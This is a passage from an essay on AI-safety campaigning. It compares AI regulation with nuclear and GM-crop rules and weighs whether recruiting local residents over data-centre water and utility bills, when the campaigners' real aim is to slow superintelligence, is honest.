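AI differs from nuclear technology in a way that favours the stepping-stone argument. Reactors and warheads were separate objects under separate authorities, so rules for one had little effect on the other. The same frontier model can help a child with homework and pose a catastrophic risk, and one company is responsible for both. A court order to change how OpenAI tests ChatGPT could therefore affect the model that worries safety researchers. Governments also built nuclear weapons in secret, whereas AI companies sell to the public and depend on its goodwill.

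Other differences favour the critics. Unlike a reactor, a trained model can be copied to another country in hours. European governments could take years to argue about GM crops because the crops were not rapidly becoming more powerful. Britain took six years to pass the Online Safety Act. Frontier models may change greatly in that time, so a law meant as a stepping stone could come too late.

### Is it honest to recruit people on their water bills?

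Some campaigners who fear extinction object to this strategy even if it works, because they think it is dishonest to invite people to a meeting about water bills when the organisers' real purpose is to stop superintelligence. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in 2025 that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly, and that officials take the danger more seriously when people state it without embarrassment. Campaigners who hide this belief also lose the chance to find out whether the public would accept it.

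The objection is stronger when campaigners doubt the grievance. Andy Masley, who directed an effective altruism group in Washington, has argued that fears about AI's water use are mostly unfounded. Someone who agrees with him but still hands out leaflets warning about water use is spreading a claim they think is false. Most counties have enough water for a data centre, so a leaflet that is fair in a dry county may be misleading elsewhere.

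Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their aim, but their reasoning can sound condescending. They suggest that "much of the population may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the risk of extinction. The Harvard audience raised its estimates after an hour-long talk, which is slight evidence against this, though its members had chosen to attend.

Defenders reply that political allies always have different motives, and that nobody considers it deceptive for a church and a trade union to support the same law. Residents who want lower utility bills still get them, whatever their allies think about superintelligence. The grievances may also have a common root, which is that a company made a decision for other people. A town can make this complaint when it learns about a data centre from a finished plan, and so can the public when it learns about a new model on its release day.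 On this view, campaigners need only answer truthfully when asked about their wider aim. People who think talk of extinction is exaggerated can still join, though they might not join a campaign about extinction alone.

This reply is convincing as long as the allies want the same thing, but it is much weaker when a company offers a good settlement. Suppose a developer promises to pay for all its power, recycle its water and cut local taxes. An adviser who cares only about the residents might tell them to accept, while one who wants to slow AI has a reason to tell them to keep fighting. If the residents do not know about that reason, they cannot judge the advice, and the adviser is using them. Public First's network and the other safety groups would also lose support if a company could show that a local campaign had hidden its purpose, because much of their appeal depends on the claim that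 AI companies mislead people.

Campaigners can avoid most of this problem by putting their wider aim in writing. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill does this, so residents who sign a petition for it can read what they are asking for, including the part unrelated to their electricity bills.
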